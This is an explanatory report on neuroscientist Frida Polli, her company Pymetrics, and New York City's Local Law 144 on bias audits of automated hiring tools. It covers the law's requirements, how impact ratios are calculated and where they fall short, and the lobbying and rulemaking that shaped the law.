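# Frida Polli's advocacy for regulating hiring algorithms and New York City Local Law 144

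## Who is Frida Polli, and what does Local Law 144 require?

Frida Polli is a neuroscientist who co-founded Pymetrics, a New York company that sold hiring software, and was its chief executive. She argued publicly that such software should be audited for bias, and Pymetrics lobbied for the bill that the New York City Council passed in November 2021 as Local Law 144. The law bars employers in the city from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. *Artificially Inevitable* (2026), a report on AI regulation by the New York City Public Advocate, calls the law a first in the nation.

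### Polli and Pymetrics

Polli spent about ten years in academic neuroscience. She holds a doctorate from Suffolk University, trained at Harvard Medical School and held a postdoctoral fellowship at MIT, according to *Frida Polli*, a profile on the consulting firm BCG's website. She told Grace Hong, in *An Interview with Frida Polli (Co-Founder and CEO of pymetrics)*, that she had liked the research but missed seeing it applied. She got the idea for Pymetrics at Harvard Business School, where recruiting took up much of the students' time and seemed inefficient to her. Harver, another hiring-software company, bought Pymetrics in 2022 and made Polli its chief data science officer, according to *Dr. Frida Polli*, a profile by Trilantic North America, an investment firm she advises. She has since returned to MIT as a visiting scholar, where she leads a project on AI and sex differences in health,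 according to the Milken Institute's *Frida Polli*.

Pymetrics sold employers a set of short, game-like tests that measured traits such as attention to detail. An algorithm then compared a candidate's results with what the employer needed in a particular job. Polli told Hong that each job at each company had its own algorithm, so a trait that helped a candidate for one job could hurt the same person's chances at another. The algorithm produced a "probabilistic estimate" of fit. At the time of the interview, Pymetrics had around 100 large clients, including Unilever, LinkedIn and Accenture. Polli also said that the company had released its method for checking algorithms for bias as open-source software, and that it removed any bias it found. Such a check counts under Local Law 144 only if an independent auditor performs it.

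### Which tools the law covers

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) applies to automated employment decision tools (AEDTs). An AEDT is a computational process, built on machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or artificial intelligence, that issues a "simplified output" such as a score, a classification or a recommendation. A tool meets the definition only if the employer uses that output to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in screening candidates for a job or employees for promotion. The law lists spam filters, calculators, spreadsheets and databases among the things that ordinarily fall outside the definition.

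The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, clarified the definition in rules that took effect in July 2023. Under those rules, a tool counts as an AEDT only if a computer at least partly determined which inputs matter and how much. A points scheme that a personnel manager writes by hand is therefore not an AEDT, even if software adds up the points. A program that only transcribes interviews or converts résumés between formats is not an AEDT either.

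The rules also give "substantially assist or replace" a closed meaning. It covers three situations:

1. The employer relies on the tool's output alone.
2. The employer uses the output as one of several criteria and gives it more weight than any other.
3. The employer uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a human decision.

Whether an employer needs an audit can depend on how much weight it gives the software's score. Suppose an employer combines a test score, an interview and a work sample. If the score counts for 40 percent and the other two for 30 percent each, the employer needs an audit. If each counts for a third, and the employer never uses the score to overrule the other two, it doesn't. Pymetrics' own product could therefore require an audit for some customers and not for others. Polli told Hong that clients used the results alongside other data,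 and a client who weighted them no more heavily than an interview would not be covered by the present rules.

The law covers every stage of selection after a person applies, not only the final choice. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection explains in its FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), that an employer may use a tool without an audit to search a résumé bank or invite applications, because those people have not yet applied for a specific position. For the law to apply, the employee must also work at least part of the time at an office in the city or, if the job is fully remote, the job must be associated with an office there. However, an employment agency located in the city must comply wherever the job is.

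### What an employer must do

First, an employer may use an AEDT only if an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. The auditor may not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, work for the employer or the vendor, or have a financial interest in either. Under the final rules, a vendor can arrange an audit and collect the data for it, but an independent auditor has to carry it out. Fortune (2021) had reported when the bill passed that vendors would conduct the audits. DCWP keeps no list of approved auditors. The employer is legally responsible, not the vendor that built the tool.

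The auditor normally uses historical data, meaning records of how the tool treated real candidates. Several employers that use the same tool can pool their records and share one audit, even if they hire for different kinds of jobs. An employer may rely on a shared audit only if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. If there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data and must explain where it came from. DCWP has set no threshold for statistical significance and no standard for test data. It forbids auditors to guess a candidate's sex or race, so people who did not disclose them are left out of the calculation, and the auditor reports only how many were left out.

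Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the latest audit on the employment section of its website, or link to one. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of candidates in each group, the rates at which they advanced or scored well, and the ratios between those rates. The employer must also post the date it began using the tool, and keep this information online for at least six months after it last uses the tool. The law does not require the employer to file anything with the city.

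Third, the employer must notify candidates who live in New York City at least ten business days before using the tool on them, and tell them which qualifications and characteristics it will assess. The employer must also disclose what type of data the tool collects, where the data comes from and how long the employer keeps it. The employer can give the notice by letter, by email, in the job posting or on its website, where a general notice need not mention any particular job. An employer that posts the notice on its website has to wait ten business days only once, and can then use the tool on later applicants as soon as they apply.

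Accounts of the law differ on whether a candidate can opt out. The statute requires a notice that will "allow a candidate to request an alternative selection process or accommodation", but the employer does not have to grant the request. The city's final rules require instructions for making such a request "if available", and expressly do not oblige an employer to provide an alternative process. DCWP's answers to employers mention only instructions for requesting a reasonable accommodation under other laws. A candidate with a disability may be entitled to a different assessment under disability law, but Local Law 144 does not entitle a candidate who simply distrusts the software to avoid it.

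An employer that breaks the law faces a civil penalty of up to $500 for a first violation and for any others on the same day, then $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, so using an unaudited tool for 30 days would cost between $14,500 and $44,000. Each failure to notify a candidate is also a separate violation, so on a plain reading the total can rise with the number of applicants. The city's lawyers can also ask a court to order compliance, and the law does not limit any right candidates already have to sue.

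### What the audit measures

The audit compares groups by one of two rates. If a tool selects candidates or sorts them into classes, the auditor calculates each group's *selection rate*, the share of its members who move forward or receive a given classification. If the tool gives scores, the auditor calculates each group's *scoring rate*, the share of its members who score above the median for the whole sample. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest group rate to get its *impact ratio*.

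If 100 men and 100 women apply for a job and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. The men's rate is higher, so their impact ratio is 1, and the women's is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

That figure matters in American employment law because of the *four-fifths rule*, a rule of thumb in the federal guidelines on employee selection. The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) generally treats a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as a sign of adverse impact. In the example, the women's rate is exactly four-fifths of the highest rate. If the tool had advanced 39 women, the ratio would have been 0.78, which is below the threshold.

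Auditors must work out the ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for the two combined. The rules include an invented example that illustrates why the combination matters. An employer scores 168 applicants for "culture fit", with these results among others:

| Group | Applicants | Scoring rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 92 | 54.3% | 1.00 |
| Women | 76 | 44.7% | 0.82 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 28 | 64.2% | 1.00 |
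| White | 40 | 37.5% | 0.58 |
| Hispanic or Latino men | 16 | 75% | 1.00 |
| Asian women | 12 | 25% | 0.33 |

The tool meets the four-fifths threshold when results are compared by sex alone, but Asian women score above the median at a third of the rate of Hispanic men. A ratio can depend on just a few people. Three of the twelve Asian women scored above the median, and one more would have raised their ratio from 0.33 to 0.44. An auditor may leave a group out of the ratios only if it makes up less than 2 percent of the data, which in a sample of this size means three people or fewer.

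The scoring rate has its own limitation because it counts only whether a person scores above the median. If half the men and half the women in a pool of 200 score above the median, the impact ratio for both sexes is 1. But the ten highest scorers could all be men, and an employer who interviewed only those ten would interview no women.

### What the law does not do

Local Law 144 sets no passing score for an audit, and neither the statute nor the city's rules use the four-fifths figure as a limit. An employer whose audit finds a ratio of 0.33 may publish the number and keep using the tool without breaking this law. DCWP confirms that employers need not act on audit results, but reminds them that federal, state and city bans on discrimination still apply. The agency enforces only the duties to audit, publish and notify, and refers complaints of actual discrimination to the city's Commission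 on Human Rights.

Those other laws include the doctrine of *disparate impact*, under which a practice that is neutral on its face can be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group, whatever the employer intended. A low impact ratio does not settle such a case, because the employer can respond that the procedure is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. Charlotte Burrows is a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces workplace discrimination law. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), she writes that the test for any screening device is "does it actually measure what the job requires?" The city's audit does not have to test for this. For example, a program that picked candidates at random from a large pool would have impact ratios close to 1, even though its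 choices would not predict job performance.

The Justice Department concluded in 2026 that the EEOC's guidelines violated civil rights law by pressuring employers into race-based decisions, according to CBS News' *DOJ finds EEOC violated civil rights laws with guidelines that pressured employers*. The EEOC plans to rescind its interpretive rules on selection procedures, which contain the four-fifths rule. The National Law Review reported a target of November 2026 for final action, and by October the plan had gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. New York audits would still calculate ratios the same way, because the city's rules contain their own formula. But the EEOC would no longer endorse the four-fifths benchmark, which gives a published ratio of 0.7 or 0.9 much of its meaning.

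The required audit covers only sex and race or ethnicity. Employers do not have to test whether a tool disadvantages older candidates or people with disabilities, though an auditor may test for more than the law requires. The statute defines the audit's categories as those that employers are "required" to report on the EEO-1, a form on which larger employers report the make-up of their workforce to the federal government. EEOC (2026) proposed in July to abolish that requirement. If the proposal becomes final, the city's definition will refer to a federal duty that no longer exists, and the city will have to amend the law or read it as preserving the old categories.

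## What did Polli argue for, and what did Pymetrics lobby for?

Polli argued that hiring software could reduce discrimination if its makers tested and corrected it. By 2023 she wanted New York to require audits of every automated hiring tool that affected the city's workers. Pymetrics lobbied for the city's bill, Int. 1894, and stood to gain from it because the company already published the kind of testing the bill would require of others.

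### People, algorithms and bias

Polli's argument began with evidence that people discriminate when they hire, which Kelly Trindel, Polli and Kate Glazebrook set out in a 2020 chapter on technology and fair hiring. Trindel and Polli worked for Pymetrics and Glazebrook for Applied, both of which sold hiring software. They cited an experiment in which applicants with white-sounding names received 50 percent more interview requests than equally qualified Black applicants. They also cited a review of many such experiments, which found no evidence that discrimination against Black applicants had declined since the late 1980s.

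Standardized tests could be worse. The chapter cites *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a 1971 Supreme Court case. Duke Power required a high school diploma and minimum scores on two written tests for jobs outside its lowest-paying department. The pass rate on the tests was 58 percent for white people and 6 percent for Black people. New York's present formula would give an impact ratio of about 0.10 for those pass rates.

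In a 2019 podcast interview with David Green, *How AI and Behavioural Science can Reduce Bias in Recruiting*, Polli acknowledged that an unchecked algorithm can copy human biases and multiply their effect. If most of a company's successful employees are white men, a model built on those employees is likely to favor white men. She gave the example of Amazon, which had dropped a résumé-scanning tool for technical jobs. The tool favored men, partly because it compared candidates with Amazon's mostly male technical staff.

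But she thought that software had one advantage over recruiters. "You can un-bias an algorithm, you cannot un-bias a human," she told Green, adding that training people to notice their unconscious bias doesn't work. Her account of "un-biasing" and the 2020 chapter describe the same procedure:

1. An employer chooses people who do a job well, and they play Pymetrics' games.
2. Pymetrics compares their traits with those of a baseline group and builds a model of what sets them apart.
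3. It runs the model on a separate test group, whose members have volunteered their demographic details, and compares the pass rates of men and women and of different ethnic groups.
4. If the rates differ, it finds the trait that causes the gap, gives it less weight or removes it, and runs the test again.
5. Once the employer has used the model on real candidates, Pymetrics checks their results for disparate impact and looks at whether the model predicted success in the job.

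Suppose a model for a sales job passes 50 percent of the men in the test group and 35 percent of the women, a ratio of 0.7. If appetite for risk causes most of the gap, Pymetrics could give that trait less weight and test the model again. This works only if the company can see which traits cause the gap, and Polli said that Pymetrics used "glass box" models for that reason. Removing a trait could make a model worse at picking good salespeople, but Polli said that Pymetrics ran hundreds of models for each job and could choose another that was equally good without the biased effect. Such a model may exist for many jobs, but not necessarily for all of them.

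Polli's contrast between people and software is stronger for correcting bias than for testing for it. Employers can calculate selection rates for human decisions too, and American employers have done so for decades. But they can't have a recruiter judge the same thousand people again while ignoring one trait.

Equal pass rates also prove less than the word "un-bias" suggests, because the model learns from the people the employer considers successful. If managers judge success poorly, the model can pass men and women at the same rate and still pick the wrong people of both sexes. Pymetrics said that it later compared its predictions with data on performance and retention, which is the right check for that problem. The résumé experiments show that human hiring is biased, but not that Pymetrics' games treated the same applicants more fairly.

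Polli's main example of the benefits was Unilever, a Pymetrics client. She told Green that the company had expanded recruiting for its early-career program from a handful of American universities to 2,500. She said it hired so many people from less wealthy backgrounds that it had to change its relocation policy, because some recruits couldn't afford to move. This is a vendor's account of its own customer, and it doesn't separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of recruiting from more universities. Polli argued that a company could not have assessed so many applicants by hand.

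### From guardrails to required audits

Polli publicly praised the technology before she clearly called for regulating it. In the 2019 interview she compared hiring software to early cars, which had no seat belts or airbags, and said that AI "needs guard rails". She was mostly talking about ethical standards from professional bodies and AI researchers. When the conversation turned to law, she said that regulation "has a role" but did not ask for compulsory audits. She placed the United States in a "muddy middle" between China's social scoring and Europe's data protection rules.

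The 2020 chapter is more specific about testing. It tells developers to check for disparate impact before they release a tool and to audit the results afterward, but presents these as steps that developers "should follow and users should demand". By November 2021 Polli was defending a particular bill. She said the technology was "incredibly positive" but could do a lot of harm without more transparency (O'Brien, 2021, *A new bill would limit employers' use of A.I. hiring tools*, Associated Press).

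Polli gave her most detailed statement on the law for a January 2023 hearing on draft rules held by the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP). She was ill, so Sara Kassir of Pymetrics read it for her, and the text appears in the department's *DCWP Rules Hearing* (2023). Harver had bought Pymetrics by the time of the hearing, but Polli said she was commenting as its founder.

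In the statement, Polli said that many New York employers sincerely wanted a more diverse workforce but had too little public information to tell which tools would help. Publishing the audits, as well as conducting them, would provide that information. On this view the law doesn't need a passing score, because an employer who sees a ratio of 0.6 for one product and 0.95 for another can buy the second.

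However, the comparison is only as reliable as the figures. Liz O'Sullivan of Parity, a company that audited such models, pointed out in a 2022 comment to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection that a sound tool will appear to discriminate against men if all the women who apply for a job happen to be well qualified and all the men poorly qualified. Two products tested on different applicants can therefore have different ratios even if they work equally well.

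Polli mainly objected that DCWP's draft would exempt "many, if not most" hiring technologies. She had understood the Council to want audits of any automated system, old or new, that collected data from applicants, analyzed it and interpreted it for the employer. She asked the agency to require audits of all systems that had consequences for the city's workers, "irrespective of their technical nuances".

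Polli described the draft rules as covering only tools that fully override human decision makers. The final rules are somewhat broader, but they still exempt an employer who gives a score no more weight than an interview, so DCWP did not grant her main request.

The law Polli supported also required much less of vendors than she said Pymetrics required of itself. She told Green that it was "unfortunate" that a hiring tool could legally have an adverse impact as long as it was related to the job, and that Pymetrics would not release a model that failed its test. Under Local Law 144, an employer can keep using a tool after publishing a poor result for it.

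### Lobbying in California, Washington and New York

In their 2020 chapter, Trindel and colleagues cited with approval ACR 125, a resolution the California State Assembly passed in September 2019. The resolution imposes no duties, but it affirms that AI may make hiring fairer than it is now and calls for ethical standards to guide how companies develop and use it. Trindel and colleagues took it as a sign that lawmakers were "growing receptive" to technology as a remedy for bias. They also mentioned two bills from early 2020, one in the California State Senate and one in the New York City Council, which they said would update outdated rules on selection tools. The chapter is evidence that Polli liked these measures, but not that Pymetrics lobbied for them.

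The company's federal lobbying is better documented. The Raben Group's *Lobbying Registration* (2020) shows that Pymetrics hired the Washington firm in June 2020. It lists the subject as legislation on "fair and ethical artificial intelligence (AI) in hiring" but doesn't name a bill. One of the two lobbyists had been a lawyer for the Democratic staff of the House Oversight Committee. Later reports, which ProPublica's *Lobbying by pymetrics* collects, list the House, the Senate, the White House and the EEOC as targets.

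Those filings cover lobbying in Washington, not at the City Council. The evidence for New York is O'Brien's report that Pymetrics lobbied for the bill, and Polli's recollection in January 2023 that she had testified to the Council's Technology Committee more than two years earlier. That timing fits the committee's hearing on 13 November 2020, where AI Now (2020), a research institute critical of the industry, also testified.

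Neither O'Brien nor Polli said how much Pymetrics spent on the city bill, which officials it approached or what amendments it wanted. A separate public dataset, the *City Clerk eLobbyist Data*, contains lobbyists' client registrations and periodic reports for the city. None of the 20 online comments on DCWP's first draft rules, in autumn 2022, came from Polli or Pymetrics.

### How the bill came to bind employers

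The bill dates from February 2020 and was originally titled "Sale of automated employment decision tools" (Stoyanovich, 2020, *Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich before New York City Council Committee on Technology*). It would have required vendors to provide bias audits of their products before selling them, according to Maurer (2020, *New York City Considers Regulating AI Hiring Tools*).

Not all of the industry agreed with Pymetrics. The Consumer Data Industry Association (2020) wrote to the committee's chair the day before the hearing to oppose the bill. Much like Polli, the association said that human hiring suffers from unconscious bias and that algorithms often reduce it, but it concluded that the city should not single out the algorithms. Polli concluded that the city should, because she also believed that an unchecked algorithm could spread the bias it learned.

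In April 2021, labor and civil society organizations asked the bill's lead sponsor, Council Majority Leader Laurie Cumbo, to replace the audit with a complete moratorium on automated hiring tools (Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, *Letter to Council Member Cumbo on Amending Intro 1894-2020*).

The Council kept the audit requirement but changed who it applied to. The final text, the New York City Council's *Int. No. 1894-A*, is dated 1 November 2021, nine days before the vote. It bars employers and employment agencies from using an unaudited tool but no longer bars vendors from selling one. The text includes no explanation of the change and no record of who asked for it.

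The Council passed the bill by 38 votes to 4 on 10 November 2021. Mayor Bill de Blasio had a month to sign or veto it. His office told the Associated Press that he supported it, but it became law in December without his signature. Yang, in *NYC Law Regulating AI Hiring Systems Needs Work*, a 2022 commentary, still described the law as requiring vendors to submit their tools for audit, as the earlier version of the bill would have done.

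The change from a ban on sales to a ban on use means the law also covers software that an employer builds for itself, if the software meets the law's definition. It also means that the customer, not the vendor, is now fined for an unaudited tool.

In practice, employers passed much of the work back to vendors. O'Sullivan told DCWP that many employers were asking their vendors for an audit report to post on their websites. HireVue, which sells video interviews and assessments, argued in the same round of comments that vendors should be responsible for providing an independent audit to their customers. Vendors can also take on the financial risk by contract. At the 2020 hearing, AI Now's managing director, Sarah Myers West, said that several prominent vendors offered to cover customers' legal fees or liabilities.

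But vendors often lacked the data for an audit. Many had chosen not to collect candidates' race and sex, partly to comply with privacy laws, and employers didn't always share what they had. Pymetrics was better prepared because it already had a test group whose members had given their demographic details. Under its rules, the city now prefers historical data on real candidates, so that group could not automatically replace an employer's own records.

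### What Pymetrics stood to gain

O'Brien reported that the bill favored firms like Pymetrics that already published fairness audits. Such a firm would have less new work than its competitors, and its customers would have a legal reason to care about something it already advertised. Shifting responsibility from vendors to employers probably strengthened the second advantage, since an employer facing daily fines has good reason to choose a product with an audit ready.

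For one of its audits, Pymetrics hired a team at Northeastern University to check that its tests did not produce a disparate impact by race or gender, according to Axios' *Taming the wild west of AI-based hiring*. Pymetrics was therefore paying its own auditors, which Local Law 144 also allows. An audit with that aim, like the one the city requires, does not cover age, disability or whether high scorers do the job well. Alex Engler's *We're using AI more and more for hiring* (2021) examined the early public audits of hiring systems and the incentives behind them, and concluded that auditing would not produce accountability on its own. Polli was more hopeful about the city's law, telling Axios that it "could be a big moment for the responsible regulation of this field".

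The broad scope that Polli wanted would also have helped Pymetrics compete with vendors of older tests. Employers have long used computer-scored tests of ability and personality, some of which involve no machine learning. If the vendors of these tests had to publish impact ratios, a low ratio would make Pymetrics' games look better. Polli said openly that she wanted "old and new technologies on an even playing field". Her request also had a public justification, since being rejected by an old test is no better for an applicant than being rejected by a new one. The New York Civil Liberties Union, which had no product to sell, also asked DCWP for a broader definition.

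An audit requirement suited the company far better than the moratorium the labor groups had proposed, which would have stopped employers in the city from using its product. But commercial interest doesn't easily explain everything Polli asked for. She argued against DCWP's narrow definition, which could have spared many Pymetrics customers the cost of an audit. Before the Council introduced the bill, she had also been calling for guardrails, and Pymetrics had released its testing code.

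## Was the law weak, and did vendors shape it?

The law was weak in several of the ways its critics described in 2021. Employers have to test for only a few kinds of bias, and they can keep using a tool that does badly on those tests. There is less evidence that vendors made the law weak. Pymetrics lobbied for the bill, but the best-documented attempts to narrow the law came from other companies and a business group after the Council had passed it. Polli opposed a narrower law.

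### Objections to the audit

Alexandra Givens, president of the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), told O'Brien that the city had chosen "a very weak and vague standard" for its audits, which could give vendors a "fig leaf" for risky products. DCWP's rules later made the standard less vague by supplying a formula for impact ratios. But the rules still let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on AI auditing. One auditor might inspect the model itself, while another works only from a spreadsheet of its results.

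Givens also objected that the audit left out age and disability. In an interview with SHRM, the human resources association, Polli replied that vendors don't get this information from candidates and that "it is illegal to ask a candidate about a disability". She agreed that there should be better safeguards and said Pymetrics had a workaround based on which past candidates had chosen accommodations.

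Her reply is stronger on disability than on age, for which she mentioned no legal obstacle. Auditors can also look for barriers without asking candidates anything. Daniel Schwarz of the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) proposed this in October 2022 testimony, which he summarized in *Testimony Regarding Tackling Bias in Automated Employment Decision Tools*. He wanted auditors to examine which traits a tool measures, whether the job requires them, and whether the tool measures them validly. For example, an auditor who plays a timed game can see that it might penalize someone with a hand tremor, even without data on how such people scored.

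Givens's third complaint was that, after late changes, the bill required little of employers beyond what civil rights law already did. Her colleague Matthew Scherer told SHRM that the original draft would have required testing tools against all anti-discrimination laws, and that the revision removed any incentive to check for other kinds of bias. Liz O'Sullivan of Parity told the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection that prospective clients might now be less motivated to pay for thorough audits. Parity's earlier audits had gone much deeper than the city's draft rules required.

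CDT was right that the law did not ban any discrimination that had been legal. But it did introduce requirements for a yearly independent audit and for publishing the results. Polli told SHRM that there had been "no place to go to see" how different products compared.

Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, thought the audit's requirements "very easy to meet". She had argued since 2020 that an audit should also check whether a tool works. At the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's January 2023 hearing, she described her team's tests of two products that infer personality from job applications. One, Crystal, frequently gave the same résumé a different personality profile depending on whether it was a PDF or plain text. The other, Humantic AI, gave the same person different profiles from a résumé and a LinkedIn page. If such errors fell equally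 on men and women, the tool would still have a good impact ratio.

Stoyanovich supported the law anyway, mainly because employers would have to tell candidates about the software. She said this supported informed consent, which had been "utterly lacking". In her 2020 testimony she had suggested a notice modeled on food labels, with a short list of the factors the tool uses, so that candidates could correct errors or improve their chances, for example by taking a certification exam. The law requires a notice before screening, but no explanation afterward. It also gives candidates less recourse than she hoped. They can request another selection process, but the employer can refuse, which Schwarz called an "empty protection".

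HireVue, the video interview company, welcomed the bill, telling O'Brien that the law would hold every vendor to standards HireVue had always supported. That fits Stoyanovich's view that vendors would find the audits easy, though a company may also welcome a rule because it already does good work. A year later, HireVue was less enthusiastic and told DCWP that the law's "one size fits all" approach might not achieve its goals.

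### What the median can hide

Even for sex and race, the audit can miss bias among the highest scorers. Suppose an employer tests 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.0. The employer interviews the 20 highest scorers, of whom 18 are men. The selection rate is 0.18 for men and 0.02 for women, so the ratio at the employer's real cutoff is 0.02/0.18, or about 0.11, but the ratio in the published audit would still be 1.0.

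DCWP's first draft compared groups' average scores. Holistic AI, a London company, warned in October 2022 that an average can be uninformative if a few scores are extreme or the scores form two clusters. DCWP switched to the median in December. *Local Law 144* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023), a paper by four of the company's researchers, then argued that the median was better than the average but still unreliable.

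In one of their theoretical examples, two groups have the same average and median score of 50, but one group's scores are more spread out. If the standard deviations are 6 and 14, about 14 percent of the more varied group scores above 65, compared with 0.6 percent of the other. An employer with a cutoff of 65 would reject nearly everyone in the less varied group, but the audit would show the two groups as perfectly equal.

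The researchers also analyzed data on 77,460 candidates from a recruitment company that had trained ten scoring models and used a cutoff of 50 out of 100. They checked each model by sex and by ethnicity, making 20 comparisons. In 16 of them, testing at the median and at the real cutoff gave the same conclusions under the four-fifths rule. In three, a group's ratio fell below 0.8 only at the real cutoff. In one of these, candidates of two or more ethnicities had a ratio of 0.85 at the median and 0.75 at the cutoff. In the remaining comparison, the median gave the worse result. The median was usually adequate at this company, and its errors were much smaller than in the invented examples.

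Filippi and colleagues suggested calculating the ratio at every possible cutoff, then reporting either the average or the share of cutoffs at which the ratio is at least 0.8. For employers with a fixed cutoff, they preferred testing that cutoff. The NYCLU had also asked that audits match the cutoff in use as closely as possible.

The median does have practical advantages. Employers that share an audit may use different cutoffs, and a ratio at a very high cutoff can depend on a handful of people. Fred Oswald, a psychologist at Rice University, pointed out to DCWP that selection rates of 1.5 and 2 percent break the four-fifths rule, although they are half a percentage point apart. Rates of 76 and 95 percent satisfy it, despite a gap of 19 points. These are good reasons to publish the number of people behind each ratio, but they don't justify testing only the middle of the range.

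### A ban, or a duty on vendors

The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (S.T.O.P.), a New York privacy group, wanted the city to stop employers from using the tools until it had effective rules. Its founder, Albert Fox Cahn, and its technology adviser, Justin Sherman, argued for this in Fast Company's *We don't need weak laws governing AI in hiring*. They called Pymetrics a leading proponent of the bill and wrote that its claims to have removed bias "largely have to be taken on faith". They argued that even if Pymetrics had corrected its model, bias could enter elsewhere in the system.

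The charge was somewhat unfair to Pymetrics, which had released its testing code and paid university researchers to examine its methods. But the testing code did not include the models themselves, and Pymetrics built a separate model for each job, so an outsider could not have checked them all.

After the Council passed the bill, Cahn and a colleague, Evan Enzer, called for a veto in Gotham Gazette's *Mayor Must Veto Bill Passed by City Council*. They compared the bill to requiring financial audits before modern accounting rules existed. Stoyanovich drew the opposite conclusion, telling SHRM that people could learn how to audit these tools "only by acting", not by letting employers continue without oversight.

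A moratorium would also have sent employers back to screening by hand, and the résumé experiments Polli cited show that people discriminate too. Cahn and Sherman acknowledged that a pause might slow some helpful technology. Their case depended on a weak audit being worse than none, which would be true if employers treated a published audit as the city's approval and bought more biased software as a result. In 2021 neither side had evidence from a working law to test that prediction.

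Mark MacCarthy, who teaches at Georgetown University, thought the city was wrong to put the duty on employers. He had testified for the original bill, which put it on vendors. About six months after enforcement began, he argued in *For fair hiring in the AI age, regulate AI vendors*, published in The Hill, that only an employer can tell whether it used a tool to make decisions. An employer can therefore decide privately that the law doesn't apply and publish nothing.

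MacCarthy thought vendors' audits would be more useful to buyers. If one tool recommends 10 of every 100 white applicants and 2 of every 100 Black applicants, its ratio is 0.2. An employer who could see that a rival tool recommends 8 of every 100 Black applicants would have a legal reason to prefer the rival. He wanted Congress to require these audits nationwide, so that vendors could not escape a city's law by refusing to sell there.

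However, a vendor's audit cannot show how a tool treats the people who apply to a particular employer. Civil rights groups, including the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund and the NYCLU, made this point about the original bill in a November 2020 letter, published as the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *RE: Int. 1894-2020* (2020). They wrote that city law measures disparate impact among the applicants or available workers for a specific job, and that the employer holds that data. O'Sullivan told DCWP that a tool might treat nurses fairly and discriminate heavily against engineers, and the combined figures could still look acceptable. The civil rights groups wanted both vendors and employers to take part in audits, which would have answered MacCarthy's objection as well as their own.

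### Did Pymetrics get its bill?

Cahn and Sherman warned that companies with millions at stake were getting close to "writing the rules of their industry". The record shows that Pymetrics lobbied for the bill, that Polli testified for it, and that the Council passed it, but not that Pymetrics wrote any of the text.

Many people outside the company also supported the bill. Stoyanovich, who had no commercial interest in the tools, spoke in "strong support" in 2020 and offered input while the bill was still being developed, according to NYU Tandon's *Julia Stoyanovich comments on NYC bill to rein in AI hiring tools*. Andrew Hamilton, a former president of the National Black MBA Association's New York chapter, also testified for it. CDIA, the consumer data trade association that opposed the bill, acknowledged that substantially more witnesses at the hearing were for it than against it.

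Stoyanovich complained in October 2022 that vendors, employers and would-be auditors had "dominated" the discussion of the law, while job applicants were missing from it. Her complaint is good evidence that companies had more access to the process than applicants did, but it doesn't show what any one company obtained.

### Who wanted the 2021 amendments?

The Council's amendments weakened some parts of the bill and strengthened others. Vendors no longer had to audit tools before sale or include a yearly audit service at no extra cost. The amendments limited the law to hiring and promotion, dropping the other terms of employment that the original had covered, and limited the required audit to sex, race and ethnicity. But they also required an independent auditor, and candidates would now learn about a tool at least ten business days before an employer used it, instead of up to 30 days afterward.

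Civil society groups had publicly asked for some of these changes. In their letters of November 2020 and April 2021, they called for independent auditors and for audits that involved employers. They had not asked the Council to exempt vendors. The Council also turned down their requests for a right to sue and for penalties for using a biased tool.

Vendors benefited when the Council removed their duty to audit, but nobody has documented who proposed the change. MacCarthy wrote that he didn't know why the Council did this, but guessed that it doubted its authority over vendors that operated in many states. The Center for Democracy & Technology complained in *Flawed NYC AI Hiring Bill is a Cautionary Tale* (2021) that the Council had watered down the bill "at the last minute behind closed doors", but did not identify who was responsible. Cahn and Enzer wrote of a "tech lobby" without naming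 a company that had sought the amendments. Pymetrics benefited from some of the amendments, but that doesn't show that it asked for them.

CDT also objected that the late changes had removed provisions on rulemaking and enforcement. DCWP wrote rules anyway, using its general powers under the City Charter, and the most visible disputes over the law's scope took place during that rulemaking.

### Who narrowed the rules?

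DCWP's first draft of the rules, published in September 2022, limited the law to the same three situations as the final rules, except that the third covered tools used to "overrule or modify" other conclusions. ADP, a large payroll and hiring software company, praised this definition in October because it excluded "supplemental uses" of machine learning. In December DCWP narrowed the definition further by deleting "or modify".

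Many others thought the definition would leave the law with little effect. Schwarz pointed out that an employer could use two automated tools, give them equal weight and have to audit neither. Shea Brown of the auditing company BABL AI said that employers very rarely used tools in the ways the draft described. Interview software, for example, typically shows a recruiter a score with the candidate's other details a click away, so the employer can say that the score was only one factor. Selvena Brooks-Powers, a council member who had voted for the law, said at the January 2023 hearing that people always play some part in hiring and that the definition could give employers a loophole.

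Polli made the same objection. Her statement shared some wording with other supporters' statements. She and Rafael Espinal of the Freelancers Union both wanted audits regardless of "technical nuances", and she and Hamilton both spoke of tools built with equity "in mind". The transcript doesn't show whether the supporters coordinated. DCWP kept the narrow definition.

The US Chamber of Commerce wanted it narrower still. In its letter, which appears in the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Comments Received by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* (2023), it asked DCWP to cover only tools that employers relied on alone. The final rules gave industry some of what it asked for, but not most of it:

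| Request | Who made it | Did DCWP agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Cover only tools used alone | US Chamber | No |
| Cover tools that merely assist a decision | Polli, NYCLU, BABL AI and others | No |
| Let a company's own staff audit its tools | ADP, US Chamber | No, though the first draft had allowed it |
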